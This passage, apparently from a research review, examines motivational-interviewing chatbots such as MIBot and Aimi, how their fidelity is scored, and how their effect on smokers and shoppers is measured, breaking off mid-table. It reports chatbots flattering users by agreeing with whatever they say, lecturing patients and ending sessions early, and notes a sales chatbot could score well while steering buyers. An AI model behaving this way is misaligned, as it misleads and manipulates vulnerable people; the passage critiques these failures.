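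Verbosity is the easiest fault to spot, because the chatbot's side of the transcript is longer than the client's. It matters more in MI than in most chatbot uses, since the client is supposed to do most of the talking. Volunteers complained that Aimi's replies were too long and that it kept paraphrasing what they had just said. MIBot's prompt forbids verbosity, but instructions may not be enough. When MIBot's 106 users described it in three words, six used "repetitive", the most common negative word. A developer could also set a hard limit on length, or have a program count the words and ask for a shorter reply.

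Language models also tend to agree with whatever the user says. Mahmood cites a comparison with human therapists in which chatbots reassured and affirmed people too often and seldom asked about their feelings in depth. In a transcript, the chatbot keeps agreeing with the client when she changes her mind. On Thursday it tells the shopper she deserves a treat after she says she has earned her boots, and on Friday it praises her honesty when she says she is hopeless with money.

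Flattery is hard to tell apart from good MI, because a reflection also follows what the client says. "You feel you've earned them" presents this as the client's opinion, while "You deserve them" endorses it. One of Aimi's volunteers found it annoying that the chatbot "repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me". MIBot's moderator should catch the worst case, in which the chatbot approves of the habit, but it does not check for flattery about the change. The standard coding scheme would also miss this, since it counts comments that side with the client as consistent with MI.

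When a chatbot gives advice without permission, it lists tips after the client has mentioned a problem. MIBot's prompt forbids this, and the two-step version also had to check whether the client had agreed to advice. Permission is hard to detect because people give it indirectly and sometimes several messages earlier. Ali's program for scoring transcripts had trouble recognising it until he instructed the program to reason about permission step by step.

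A chatbot can also be too reluctant to advise. Someone who asks for advice has given permission for it, but one volunteer complained that when she asked Aimi for a suggestion, it phrased the suggestion as a question. Another thought the coach should explain how walking would help his health instead of asking him.

A chatbot may also lose sight of the goal in a long conversation. The shopper might mention a bad day at work, and twenty messages later the chatbot is helping her write to her manager. Aimi's developers point to research showing that language models do worse as conversations get longer. To counter this, Aimi stores the current stage outside the conversation and gives the model instructions for that stage at every turn. If a message strays from the subject, Aimi acknowledges it and steers back. One volunteer who wandered off topic noticed that it "will eventually connect back".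 But sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so the test is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would stay on track over months of use.

Steering back can also do harm. The developers' example of an off-topic message is stress at work during a session about exercise. For the shopper, stress at work may be the reason she opens the app every evening, and a chatbot that treats it as off-topic will miss what the shopping does for her. She may also have changed the subject because she wanted to stop talking about her goal, so the chatbot should check whether she still wants to discuss it before returning to it.

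Finally, a chatbot that works in English may do worse in other languages. Its phrasing may be stiff or too formal, its reflections may miss idioms, and its replies may slip back into English. The studies of MIBot and Aimi recruited only fluent English speakers, so they cannot show how large the problem is. Translating the prompt would not be enough, because MIBot's prompt bans English openings such as "It sounds like", and a chatbot in Spanish would have its own stock phrases for clinicians to find. The Toronto group's method of correction should still work if the clinicians who read the transcripts speak their clients' language.

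## Checking that the chatbot follows the method

The Toronto group revised MIBot's prompt until its clinicians liked the conversations they read. Fidelity scoring turns such judgements into numbers that other teams can check, but few chatbot developers have used it. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* that only 6 of the 15 studies in Karve and colleagues' review checked fidelity.

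### How raters score a conversation

The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) mainly tests whether a counsellor is competent, and trainers use it in teaching. The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) is older and more detailed. Researchers use it to study what happens in a session, so it covers the client's words as well as the counsellor's. Version 2.5, which Ali used, has 19 codes for the counsellor. With either system, the rater codes each utterance, which is a stretch of speech or text that expresses one thought. A reply may contain several utterances, such as a reflection followed by a question.

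A MITI rater first gives the whole session four global ratings from 1 to 5. The ratings for cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk average to a technical score, and those for partnership and empathy average to a relational score. The rater then counts the counsellor's utterances in a random 20-minute segment and works out two figures:

- The share of complex reflections is the number of complex reflections divided by the number of all reflections.
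- The reflection-to-question ratio is the number of reflections divided by the number of questions.

Jha and colleagues use these thresholds for competence:

| MITI measure | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score | 3.5 | 4 |
| Share of complex reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1 | 2 |

The MISC also yields two percentages that chatbot studies often report. The share of MI-consistent replies is the proportion of the counsellor's utterances that the method recommends. The share of change talk is the client's change talk divided by the total of their change talk and sustain talk.

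### A worked calculation

Suppose the shopper returns after another week, and her goal is still to feel less drawn to the app.

| Chatbot | Code | Shopper | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How was your week?" | Open question | "I only opened the app twice." | Change talk |
| "Twice all week. What were the other evenings like?" | Simple reflection, open question | "I wasn't cross with myself at bedtime." | Change talk |
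| "The shopping had been souring your evenings." | Complex reflection | "I do miss browsing, though." | Sustain talk |
| "Browsing was how you switched off. Did you buy anything?" | Complex reflection, closed question | "One scarf. I'd like a week with nothing at all." | Neutral, then change talk |
| "You should delete the app." | Advice without permission | "No, I'm keeping it." | Sustain talk |
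| "That's your decision. You'd like a week with nothing bought." | Emphasis on autonomy, simple reflection | "I'll start on Monday." | Change talk |

Two of the chatbot's four reflections are complex (50%), which counts as good. It asked three questions, so its ratio of reflections to questions is 1.3, which is fair. Seven of its nine utterances (78%) are MI-consistent, all except the closed question and the advice. The shopper made four remarks in favour of the change and two against it, so her share of change talk is 67%.

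The global ratings require judgement. A rater might give 4 for cultivating change talk but 3 for softening sustain talk, because the order to delete the app provoked some sustain talk. If the rater also gave 3 for partnership and 4 for empathy, each pair would average 3.5, which rates as fair.

A real session is much longer, so one reply affects the ratios less. But the chatbot could improve both ratios in a session of any length by adding a guess about her feelings to every reply, whether or not she wanted one.

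### Using a language model as the rater

Coding by hand is slow, so the Toronto group wrote AutoMISC, a program that uses a language model to split a transcript into utterances and code each one. Ali and colleagues ran it on MIBot's conversations with 106 smokers. For comparison, they ran it on transcripts of counselling demonstrations from public websites, 155 of high quality and 104 of low quality.

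| Average | MIBot | High-quality demonstrations | Low-quality demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent replies | 98% | 92% | 48% |
| Reflections per question | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Change talk | 59% | 53% | 23% |

MIBot clearly beat the bad demonstrations. Its lead over the good ones is harder to interpret, because they were demonstrations and many dealt with habits other than smoking.

Ali and colleagues also departed from the MISC formula by counting every question as MI-consistent, including closed ones. Under this rule, the chatbot in the worked example would score 89% instead of 78%. Ali and colleagues expect the rule to have little effect on their results because neither MIBot nor good counsellors ask many closed questions. That may be true of experts, but in the study of Aimi, the exercise chatbot, about 39% of a novice coach's questions were closed. The rule could have favoured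 either MIBot or the demonstrators, depending on which asked more closed questions.

To check AutoMISC, two MI clinicians and two other team members hand-coded the 821 utterances in ten of the MIBot conversations. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Overall kappa was 0.68 for the chatbot's utterances and 0.67 for the smokers', levels that researchers usually call substantial agreement. AutoMISC's agreement with the two clinicians on the chatbot's utterances was slightly lower, at 0.63 and 0.58.

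These figures are for broad categories. Ali later ran AutoMISC with a newer model and the full set of codes. It matched the code that human raters had agreed on for 68% of the chatbot's utterances and 76% of the smokers'. He had refined the program's instructions on the same ten conversations, so these percentages may be too high. On 133 demonstrations that other researchers had coded, it matched their codes for 65% of the counsellors' turns and 77% of the clients', but the comparison is inexact because they used a simpler scheme.

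AutoMISC is better at sorting whole sessions. Ali could tell the high-quality demonstrations from the low-quality ones 87% of the time using only the share of MI-consistent replies. So AutoMISC looks useful for catching bad counselling, but less useful for ranking two counsellors who both score above 90%.

The score also depends on the version of the rater. When the newer version of AutoMISC scored the same MIBot conversations, reflections per question fell from 1.3 to 0.9 and the share of change talk rose from 59% to 68%. To tell whether a new prompt has improved their chatbot, developers should therefore score the old and new conversations with the same version.

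The smokers' own ratings were less favourable than AutoMISC's. They gave MIBot an average of 42 out of 50 for empathy, while patients in an earlier study gave nurses 46. Full marks came from 11% of the smokers and 48% of the patients. The two groups differ in many ways, including that the patients had met a nurse about their own health, while the smokers were paid volunteers typing to software. The abstract of Ali's thesis describes MIBot's empathy as higher than that of typical human counsellors, which conflicts with the paper's comparison. Neither comparison is strong enough to show how MIBot's empathy ranks against a human's.

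### Clients who cannot react

Jha and colleagues, at a psychiatric hospital in Bengaluru, used human raters and real patients' words. They chose ten language models from a public ranking in May 2025 and tested them on two sets of transcripts. The first set contained 96 written conversations about alcohol or tobacco, based on training videos and clinicians' memories of clients. A psychiatrist had rewritten the therapist's lines as well as she could, with no time limit. The second set contained 34 recorded sessions with patients who used alcohol, opioids or other drugs.

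For each conversation, the researchers gave a model the original transcript up to one of the client's remarks and had it write the next reply. They saved that reply for scoring but kept the human therapist's reply in the transcript when they asked for the next one. The model therefore never saw its own earlier replies, and the client's next remark was always a response to the human.

On the written transcripts, eight of the ten models reached at least the fair level on all four MITI measures, and the best did about as well as the psychiatrist. The three strongest models were then tested on the recorded sessions.

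| Recorded sessions | Psychiatrist | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complex reflections | 39% | 96% or more |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Typical length of a reply | 7 words | 27 to 46 words |

The researchers ranked the therapists on each session by the four MITI measures and by brevity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 of the 34 sessions, and the psychiatrist came first in 7.

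Jha and colleagues warn that the models' lead may come partly from how the responses are scored. A therapist who says "yeah" gets no code, even when that is the most natural response, while a complex reflection always improves the score. In one session, a patient described learning that the doctors had moved his mother to a palliative ward. The psychiatrist said "Okay," while all three models wrote a reflection on how hard that must have been. The reflections read better, but nobody knows how the patient would have reacted to them, or to getting one after nearly everything he said.

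The frozen design also hides the effects of the models' mistakes. A client cannot lose patience with a model's long replies, and a misjudged question cannot send the conversation the wrong way, because the human therapist's next line brings it back. Ratings of partnership are especially hard to interpret because the client is answering the human therapist, not the model.

In a test at Flinders University in Australia, human actors played patients in continuous 45-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Jha and colleagues report that it scored 2.5 on the technical measure and 2.7 on the relational one, both below fair. According to *AI Not Ready to Coach Health Future*, an article in mivision, an Australian magazine for health professionals, the chatbot began with reflections and affirmations but later lectured the patients, gave them long bulleted lists and tried to end conversations early. Jha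 and colleagues think the simpler prompt in the Flinders test may explain the lower scores. This is plausible, but the frozen design used in Bengaluru would have hidden this kind of drift even if it had occurred there.

The Bengaluru team also asked two other psychiatrists to guess whether a human or a model had written the therapist's lines. The psychiatrists knew that two-thirds of the transcripts came from models. They were right 56% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing "model" at random two times in three. Answering "model" every time would have scored 67%. The two psychiatrists agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.11).

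This test used the written transcripts, in which the human's lines were polished and closer in length to the models'. In the recorded sessions, length alone might have revealed which lines came from a model. The psychiatrist who wrote the human lines for the first set was also one of the two people who learned to code for the study. The researchers hid who had written each version, but she may have recognised her own work.

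### Better scores and irritated users

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* reports that Aimi's developers had 18 volunteers try three coaches, including Aimi, and then had an MI trainer code the conversations using the MISC. The table gives the median for each coach.

| Median score | Aimi | Novice coach | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent replies | 100% | 100% | 100% |
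| Open questions, as a share of questions | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Complex reflections, as a share of reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Overall rating, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

The share of MI-consistent replies does not distinguish the three, because all of them got full marks, even the script with its ready-made answers. Aimi scored higher than the coach on the other percentages and ratios, but with so few volunteers, only the differences in open questions and change talk were statistically significant. Both had an overall rating of 4, which corresponds to average competence.

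The coach was a weak benchmark, a member of the research group who had taken a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher. A single expert did all the coding. The change talk also came from volunteers who were role-playing.

The volunteers' complaints that Aimi kept paraphrasing them are more informative, because its ratio of reflections to questions, 0.84, is still below the MITI's threshold for fair competence. Aimi would have to reflect even more or ask fewer questions to reach it. Asking fewer questions might please the volunteers who wanted that, but only if Aimi offered suggestions instead. The ratio was designed for spoken sessions, where a reflection takes a few seconds and the speaker's voice adds warmth. People reading text may need far fewer reflections, and no study described here has established the right number for them.

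### Simulated clients who can walk away

Developers can test the chatbot without fixed transcripts or volunteers by having a second language model play the client. This simulated client reacts to what the chatbot says, but it tends to be too agreeable. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can badly distort a test.

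The researchers, also in Toronto, drew up 83 client profiles from MIBot's conversations with real smokers. Each listed the person's background, motives for quitting, barriers and possible next steps. An ordinary simulated client was given its whole profile at the start, while the stricter version, Evoke-Sim, began with only the background. Software released at most one further item per turn, and only if the counsellor had asked about that kind of information. The client refused to discuss next steps until it had voiced enough change talk. It ended the session if the counsellor pushed for a plan too often or failed to bring out both sides of its ambivalence within ten turns.

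Three chatbots counselled both kinds of client. One had instructions to persuade and confront, another used MIBot's prompt, and the third, MI-Evoke, was a version of MIBot adapted to this task. A session counted as successful if the client committed to quitting after discussing next steps.

| Counsellor | Success, ordinary clients | Success, stricter clients | MITI global score, ordinary | MITI global score, stricter |
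|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational chatbot | 89% | 0% | 2.19 | 1.05 |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% | 4.70 | 3.81 |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% | 4.44 | 4.37 |

The ordinary clients agreed to quit with almost any counsellor, even one that argued with them, so developers who test a chatbot only on such clients could easily conclude that a bad one works. The global scores showed that the confrontational chatbot was a bad counsellor, but its share of complex reflections did not. A counsellor can evidently bully a client and still produce complex reflections, since 65% to 68% of this chatbot's reflections were complex, well above the threshold for "good".

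The stricter clients are a harder test, but the researchers programmed them to refuse, or defend smoking, whenever the counsellor departs from MI. The confrontational chatbot was therefore bound to fail, and its failure is no evidence that confrontation would fail with real smokers. MI-Evoke had the advantage of receiving the simulator's own signals about the client's state during the conversation. Real clients don't supply these, so its 99% result is weak evidence of how it would do with people.

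The simulated clients did not match the smokers they were based on very closely either. They stated invented facts in about half of their turns (55% for the ordinary clients and 47% for the stricter ones), compared with a calculated baseline of 7% for the real smokers. The same model, GPT-5.2, played both sides of the conversation and gave the MITI scores. Simulated clients are useful for finding faults, such as a habit of rushing into planning, before any real person uses the chatbot, but they cannot replace tests with real people.

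### What a high score proves

A high fidelity score shows that a chatbot's replies resemble those of a trained counsellor. Jha and colleagues presume that fidelity is related to how well treatment works, citing a 2014 review by Magill and colleagues. But Magill's larger 2018 review found only weak links between technique, the client's share of change talk and later behaviour. Elliott and colleagues found that complex reflections did no better than simple ones, which makes the models' 96% in Bengaluru much less impressive.

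Among the trials that Forsberg and colleagues discuss, those that measured fidelity or used a manual tended to show smaller effects, perhaps because they were more rigorous. Nobody has yet identified a fidelity score above which clients reliably benefit.

The closest thing to a test with chatbots is a comparison of two versions of MIBot. Version 6.3B reflected more than version 6.3A but earned lower empathy ratings, and smokers' confidence rose about equally with both. Ali had more success studying what the smokers said. He scored each remark by how strongly it favoured quitting and measured how steeply the scores rose during the conversation. A steeper rise went with a slightly larger gain in confidence a week later (the correlation was 0.28 for version 6.3A and 0.20 for version 6.3B, the second just short of statistical significance). The smokers whose scores rose more steeply may have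 been readier to quit to begin with, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the gain, though it could help in choosing which conversations to read.

Low scores are probably more useful than high ones. A chatbot that keeps giving advice without permission is not delivering MI, and its developers can fix that before they measure anything else.

The scores also leave out whether the person chose the goal. In the worked example, the shopper had asked for help, but the chatbot's figures would be the same if a bank had set the goal without telling her. If a clothes shop ran the chatbot to get her to buy more, a rater who accepted that as the change goal would swap the codes for her remarks. "I do miss browsing" would become change talk, and her share of change talk would be 33% instead of 67%. The chatbot's complex reflections, its ratio and its share of MI-consistent replies would not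 change. A sales chatbot that was better at drawing out talk in favour of buying could therefore score well on every measure.

Raters do look for some signs of respect, since the MITI has a rating for partnership and a code for emphasising autonomy. But when the Bengaluru raters coded 100 transcripts to check how closely they agreed, they found only 8 utterances that emphasised autonomy, compared with 1,436 questions. None of the four competence measures directly includes the autonomy code, so a chatbot could pass without ever telling the client that the choice is hers.

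One-sided listening can raise the score, because the technical rating measures how well the counsellor cultivates change talk and softens sustain talk. That standard is reasonable when the person has asked the counsellor to steer. If she has asked for help deciding, a counsellor who gives both sides equal attention would be right to do so but could lose points.

Developers could check separately for one-sidedness by comparing how often the chatbot reflects remarks for and against the change. In the worked example, the chatbot reflected all three of the shopper's remarks for the change that it had a chance to answer, and one of her two remarks against it. That tilt is acceptable because she chose the direction. If the chatbot promises neutrality, it should reflect about the same proportion of remarks on each side over a long conversation, and reflect them equally fully.

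## Measuring whether people want less

A chatbot can follow motivational interviewing closely without reducing how much the person wants the habit. Researchers have to ask people whether their desire has changed, but most have asked about quitting instead.

### What each question captures

Researchers mostly ask smokers for five self-ratings, which only partly match the four senses of wanting less: a weaker craving, a lower opinion of the habit, a stronger wish to be free of the desire, and less of the behaviour.

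| Measure | Typical question | What a higher rating means (lower, for craving) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How important is it to you to quit? | She values quitting more |
| Confidence | How confident are you that you would succeed? | She thinks she is more able to quit |
| Readiness | How ready are you to quit now? | She feels more prepared to act |
| Intention | How likely are you to make this change? | She expects to act differently |
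| Craving | How strong is your urge to smoke? | She feels less desire |

Importance comes closest to measuring her judgement of what smoking is worth, but only loosely. She may rate quitting as more important because of a bad scan and still think the cigarette after dinner is the best part of her day. Readiness and intention are forecasts of what she will do. Only craving measures her felt desire to smoke, and none of the five measures whether she wishes she didn't have that desire.

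MIBot's developers chose confidence as their main result because earlier research found it to be the best of the three readiness ratings at predicting who manages to quit. It is also the rating least directly related to desire. A smoker who hears about nicotine patches for the first time may become much more confident of quitting without wanting a cigarette any less. Someone whose craving has faded will probably feel more confident too, so a rise in confidence alone is not enough to tell whether a smoker wants cigarettes less.

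### MIBot's 106 smokers

Ali and colleagues had smokers rate importance, confidence and readiness from 0 to 10 just before talking to MIBot, just after, and a week later. Every participant smoked at least five cigarettes a day.

| Average rating | Before | Just after | One week later | Change after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
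| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |

(The changes come from unrounded ratings, so they can differ slightly from the averages shown.)

Ali and colleagues report that confidence rose in 61% of the smokers, stayed the same in 26% and fell in 13%. Most (92%) enjoyed the conversation, and 66% found it helpful. For comparison, they cite a study in which confidence rose by 2.5 points after five sessions with human counsellors over ten weeks.

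Nobody asked the smokers about craving. The half-point rise in importance is the most relevant evidence about wanting less, and it suggests that they came to value quitting slightly more. The much larger rise in confidence means that they thought they were more likely to succeed, though their confidence was still below the middle of the scale.

### Why confidence would have risen anyway

Part of the rise in confidence probably comes from how the researchers chose the smokers. MI is for ambivalent people, so the researchers screened 159 people and kept the 106 who had low confidence (5 or less) or who were confident but did not think quitting was important. They also used the screening rating as the "before" rating.

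People's ratings vary from day to day. Someone who usually feels fairly confident may answer on a bad morning, score 4 and qualify for the study. A week later she is likely to be back to normal, and this change, called regression to the mean, counts as improvement.

Suppose that 300 smokers take the survey and that nothing changes their confidence. Half have a usual level of 3 and half have a usual level of 6. On any given day, a third of each group rate themselves two points too low, a third get it right and a third rate themselves two points too high.

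- The 150 smokers with a usual level of 3 give ratings of 1, 3 or 5. All of them pass the screen, with an average of 3.
- Among the 150 with a usual level of 6, only the 50 who happen to answer 4 pass.
- The 200 who pass have an average of 3.25. A week later, the first group again averages 3, but the 50 others average 6, so the overall average is 3.75.

Confidence has risen by half a point without anyone having talked to a chatbot.

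A standard formula gives a rough estimate of the rise expected from regression to the mean: (1 − *r*) × (*M* − *m*), where *M* is the average rating of everyone screened, *m* is the average of those selected, and *r* is the correlation between two ratings a week apart. For MIBot, *m* was 2.8. If the 53 people who failed the screen averaged 7.5, which is a guess, *M* would be about 4.4. The expected rise would then be 0.5 if *r* is 0.7, and 0.8 if *r* is 0.5. On these assumptions, regression to the mean explains a good part of the 1.7-point rise, but not all of it.

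The rest may not have come from MI. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the smokers were paid volunteers and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Spending 20 minutes thinking about smoking might also raise confidence, whatever the chatbot says. The study had no control group, which would have shared these influences.

### The same gain from different chatbots

The two-step version of MIBot, which picks a technique before writing each reply, had nearly the same result. Ali screened 165 smokers in the same way and kept 93. After a week, their confidence had again risen by 1.7 points, from 2.7 to 4.5. Readiness rose by 0.3, which was not significant, and importance was unchanged at 6.1.

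So people can become much more confident about quitting without valuing it more than before. Smokers rated two chatbots quite differently for empathy, but the gains were similar, which also suggests that the gain came mostly from something the studies shared, such as the screening or the subject of the conversation.

The group's earlier work gives more reason to think so. In *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (2023), Brown, Kumar and colleagues tested four versions of MIBot on 349 smokers. Every version asked the same five questions: what the smokers liked most about smoking, what they liked least, what they would like to change, what that change would look like, and what steps it would take. The simplest version thanked smokers for each answer, while the other three replied with reflections written by GPT-2 XL, an early language model.

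| Version | Smokers | Confidence after a week | Importance | Readiness | Tried to quit: week before, week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 52 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.4 | Not recorded, 35% |
| With reflections | 98 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 39%, 34% |
| Better reflections | 99 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 26%, 25% |
| Better reflections, longer conversation | 100 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 | 40%, 38% |

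Confidence rose by 1.0 with questions but no reflections, and by only 0.3 more with the fullest version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brown and colleagues conclude that asking the questions accounts for most of the gain in confidence. This may overstate the effect of the questions, because all four groups were selected for low confidence with the same kind of screen, and regression to the mean could have produced part of the rise in each.

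With the longest version, confidence rose from 3.3 to 4.1 during the conversation and then to 4.7 over the following week. It also rose further that week with the other three versions. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern, because people who answer the same question twice within half an hour tend to remember their first answer, while a week later they answer it anew. But some smokers may also have cut down that week and found it easier than they expected.

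Brown and colleagues see signs that reflections helped in other ways. Smokers rated the fullest version's empathy at 36 out of 50, compared with 31.5 for the questions alone. The paper describes the fullest version as the only one with significant rises in importance and readiness, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The paper's table also shows a significant rise in importance for the first version with reflections (*p* = 0.03). Readiness rose by 0.4 with both the fullest version and the questions alone, and the rise with questions alone probably missed significance because that group was half the size.

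The study doesn't show that reflections are useless either. The researchers did not randomly assign smokers to versions, and the groups were far too small to detect a difference of 0.3. Given how much the ratings varied, a trial would need about 850 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The reflections were also poor by current standards. When one smoker said that quitting all at once would suit him best, the chatbot replied, "A smoker can't really do that." Under strict rules, raters judged only 55% of the improved generator's reflections to be consistent with MI, although a filter then removed some of the bad ones.

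Confidence rose by more than a point in the three versions with figures for both weeks, but the number of people who tried to quit did not change significantly in any of them. Brown and colleagues defined an attempt as 24 hours without a cigarette, though they suspect that participants understood the question differently. A week may also be too short for new confidence to lead to an attempt.

The researchers also assessed whether people had resolved their ambivalence, by combining each person's change in confidence with what they said they had realised about their smoking. By this measure, 93 of the 349 smokers had moved towards quitting, 13 had moved towards continuing to smoke, and 243 had not clearly moved either way. So most were probably still ambivalent a week later.

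### Intention without a change of mind

Unlike the MIBot studies, a study of eating habits compared two chatbots by having the same people use both. For *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 people who meant to improve their diet within six months but not in the next 30 days, and they describe 24 of them. Each person had two conversations of about ten minutes, one with a language model alone and one with the same model given instructions and examples for MI. They discussed one dietary concern, such as too much sugar or too little fruit, in one conversation and a second concern in the other. The researchers varied which chatbot came first.

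Before and after each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to make an immediate change. Their ratings rose after both chatbots, and clearly more after the MI one. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this difference, since the same people used both.

Participants' beliefs about the risks of their diet, the benefits of a better one and the obstacles to changing did not shift detectably. Bak and colleagues expected this, because people at this stage usually know the arguments already. Participants therefore expected to act differently without thinking differently about what they ate. The researchers did not ask how much they craved sugar or salt.

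The result depends on a single question, which participants answered minutes after the conversation. They also shared their screens so the researchers could watch, which may have encouraged them to sound determined. The plain chatbot was a weak comparison, since participants complained about its long paragraphs and lack of follow-up questions.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from MI. The MI chatbot had instructions to make people think about the bad consequences of their habits, and it gave dietary recommendations. It asked one participant how her "sugar addiction" fitted with the kind of person she wanted to be. She found this uncomfortable but said it pushed her to take the matter more seriously. A counsellor might ask a gentler version to help someone notice a gap between their habits and their values, but the chatbot's wording is close to an argument for change.

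### A gain that faded within a month

Intention measured after ten minutes may not last, and confidence may not either. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, followed 60 Australians waiting for eating-disorder treatment. They randomly assigned half to a 30-minute session with a chatbot and the other half to information sheets on the same subjects.

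The chatbot followed a script based on an enhanced form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), not MI. CBT works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. The chatbot assessed people's symptoms and taught them about the effects of starvation, the cycle that maintains an eating disorder, and regular eating. The trial is useful because the researchers asked about importance and confidence on the same 0 to 10 scale and kept asking for three months.

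| Average rating | Before | Within 72 hours | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, chatbot | 4.9 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Confidence, information sheets | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Importance, chatbot | 8.8 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Importance, information sheets | 8.8 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 |

Confidence rose by 1.6 points after the chatbot session, but most of that gain was gone a month later. At three months, confidence was not significantly higher than at the start. Regression to the mean probably does not explain the initial rise, because Sharp and colleagues had not selected people for low confidence and the comparison group hardly changed. Importance stayed about the same in both groups, but it had little room to rise from 8.8.

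This makes it harder to credit MI for the MIBot results. Immediately after the conversation, a chatbot that mostly taught people about their illness had raised confidence by 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for MIBot. The comparison is rough because the patients differed from MIBot's smokers in many ways, but it shows that a rise of this size does not require MI, and that a follow-up after one week may be too early to detect the decline.

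Confidence was also a poor guide to how the patients were doing. In the month when the chatbot group's confidence fell back, their eating-disorder symptoms improved from 4.0 to 3.5 on a six-point scale, while the comparison group's went from 4.0 to 3.9. About half of each group had started treatment by then, so treatment rates probably do not explain the difference.

### Craving

Craving is the most direct measure of whether people want less, but chatbot researchers have rarely used it. Of the 15 studies of AI-delivered MI in Karve and colleagues' table, only one included craving as an outcome.

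In that study, *A Therapeutic Relational Agent for Reducing Problematic Substance Use (Woebot)*, Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues (2021) adapted the mental health chatbot Woebot for people with alcohol or drug problems. Karve and colleagues call the programme "MI-informed", but Prochaska and colleagues describe Woebot as informed by CBT, so it is best understood as CBT with some MI. CBT for addiction often teaches people to recognise urges and get through them without acting on them, so if users' craving fell, the CBT could be responsible.

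The study was a before-and-after pilot with 101 adults and no control group. Karve and colleagues list "craving reduction" among its outcomes, but people tend to look for help when a habit is at its worst, so their craving would probably ease somewhat even without the chatbot. The pilot cannot show that MI by chatbot weakens craving, but it is a reason to run a controlled trial.

The research on human counsellors described so far also leaves open whether people came to want less, because it mostly measured what they did. Krigel and colleagues came closer to measuring desire by asking college smokers to rate the attractions of smoking, and a single conversation shifted the ratings. But neither of their sessions was full MI, and finding smoking less attractive in general is different from feeling less urge to smoke.

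MI could plausibly reduce or increase craving. If it leads people to smoke or shop less, their urges may weaken as the routine breaks down. But reactance may make the habit more tempting if they feel that the chatbot is pushing them. The questions could also temporarily trigger an urge. For example, MIBot's 2023 versions began by asking smokers what they liked most about smoking, and the longest one then asked what else they liked.

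### What a proper test would measure

A trial that set out to learn whether people want less would need a separate question for each of the four senses. For the shopper who asked to feel less drawn to her shopping app, the measurements might be these:

| Sense of wanting less | What to ask or record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker craving | "How strong is your urge to open the app right now?" | At random moments on several evenings |
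| Lower opinion of the habit | "How much good does the evening shopping do you?" | Before the conversation and at each follow-up |
| Stronger wish to be free of the desire | "How much do you wish you didn't feel drawn to it?" | Before the conversation and at each follow-up |
| Less of the behaviour | Visits to the app and purchases, from her phone's records | Throughout |

Researchers should also ask about confidence, since it may help explain who succeeds, but they should not count it as wanting less.

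Craving needs the most careful measurement because it comes and goes. The shopper may honestly rate her urges 1 on a Sunday morning when she would have said 8 on Thursday night. Asking her at random moments avoids relying on her memory or on a single rating. The researchers should also record whether a sale alert had just arrived, because after she silences the alerts, she may feel the urge less often but just as strongly whenever she sees one. That would still help her, but it would be more a change in her surroundings than in how much she wants.

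A person's rating of how much she wishes to be free of the desire is hard to interpret without her craving rating. If the conversation works, she may wish more strongly that she didn't feel drawn to the app. But once she no longer feels drawn to it, her wish rating could fall because she has succeeded.

The comparison groups matter as much as the questions. Ali and colleagues plan a randomised trial comparing a single MIBot session with a simpler digital programme. Regression to the mean would affect both groups equally, so it would not explain a difference between them. A third group that answered the same questions without getting reflections would show whether the rest of the method adds anything beyond the questions. If the researchers select people by a rating, they should take a second rating on another day and use that as the baseline.

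Follow-up should last at least three months, given how quickly confidence faded in the eating-disorder trial. The people collecting the ratings should not know which chatbot each participant used. The researchers should tell participants that their pay does not depend on their answers. They should decide in advance which measure will count as success, because with five or six ratings and several follow-ups, at least one is likely to improve by chance.

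## Testing whether people act differently, and for how long

The shopper may feel confident after a conversation and still open the shopping app that evening. To learn whether MI changes what people do, researchers have to assign people to it at random and follow them for months. They have done this many times with human counsellors, but rarely with chatbots.

### What human counsellors achieve

The best evidence concerns alcohol and drugs. *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol* presents a 2023 review by Schwenker and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They pooled 93 randomised trials, 72 of them from the United States, with 22,776 participants in total. Counsellors met clients individually and face to face, most often for a single session.

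The review reports effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores. With a difference of 0.5, the average person in the MI group does better than about 69% of the comparison group. With 0.1, the figure is 54%, close to the 50% that would mean no difference. In the table, positive numbers favour MI, and "n.s." marks results compatible with no difference.

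| MI compared with | Just after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
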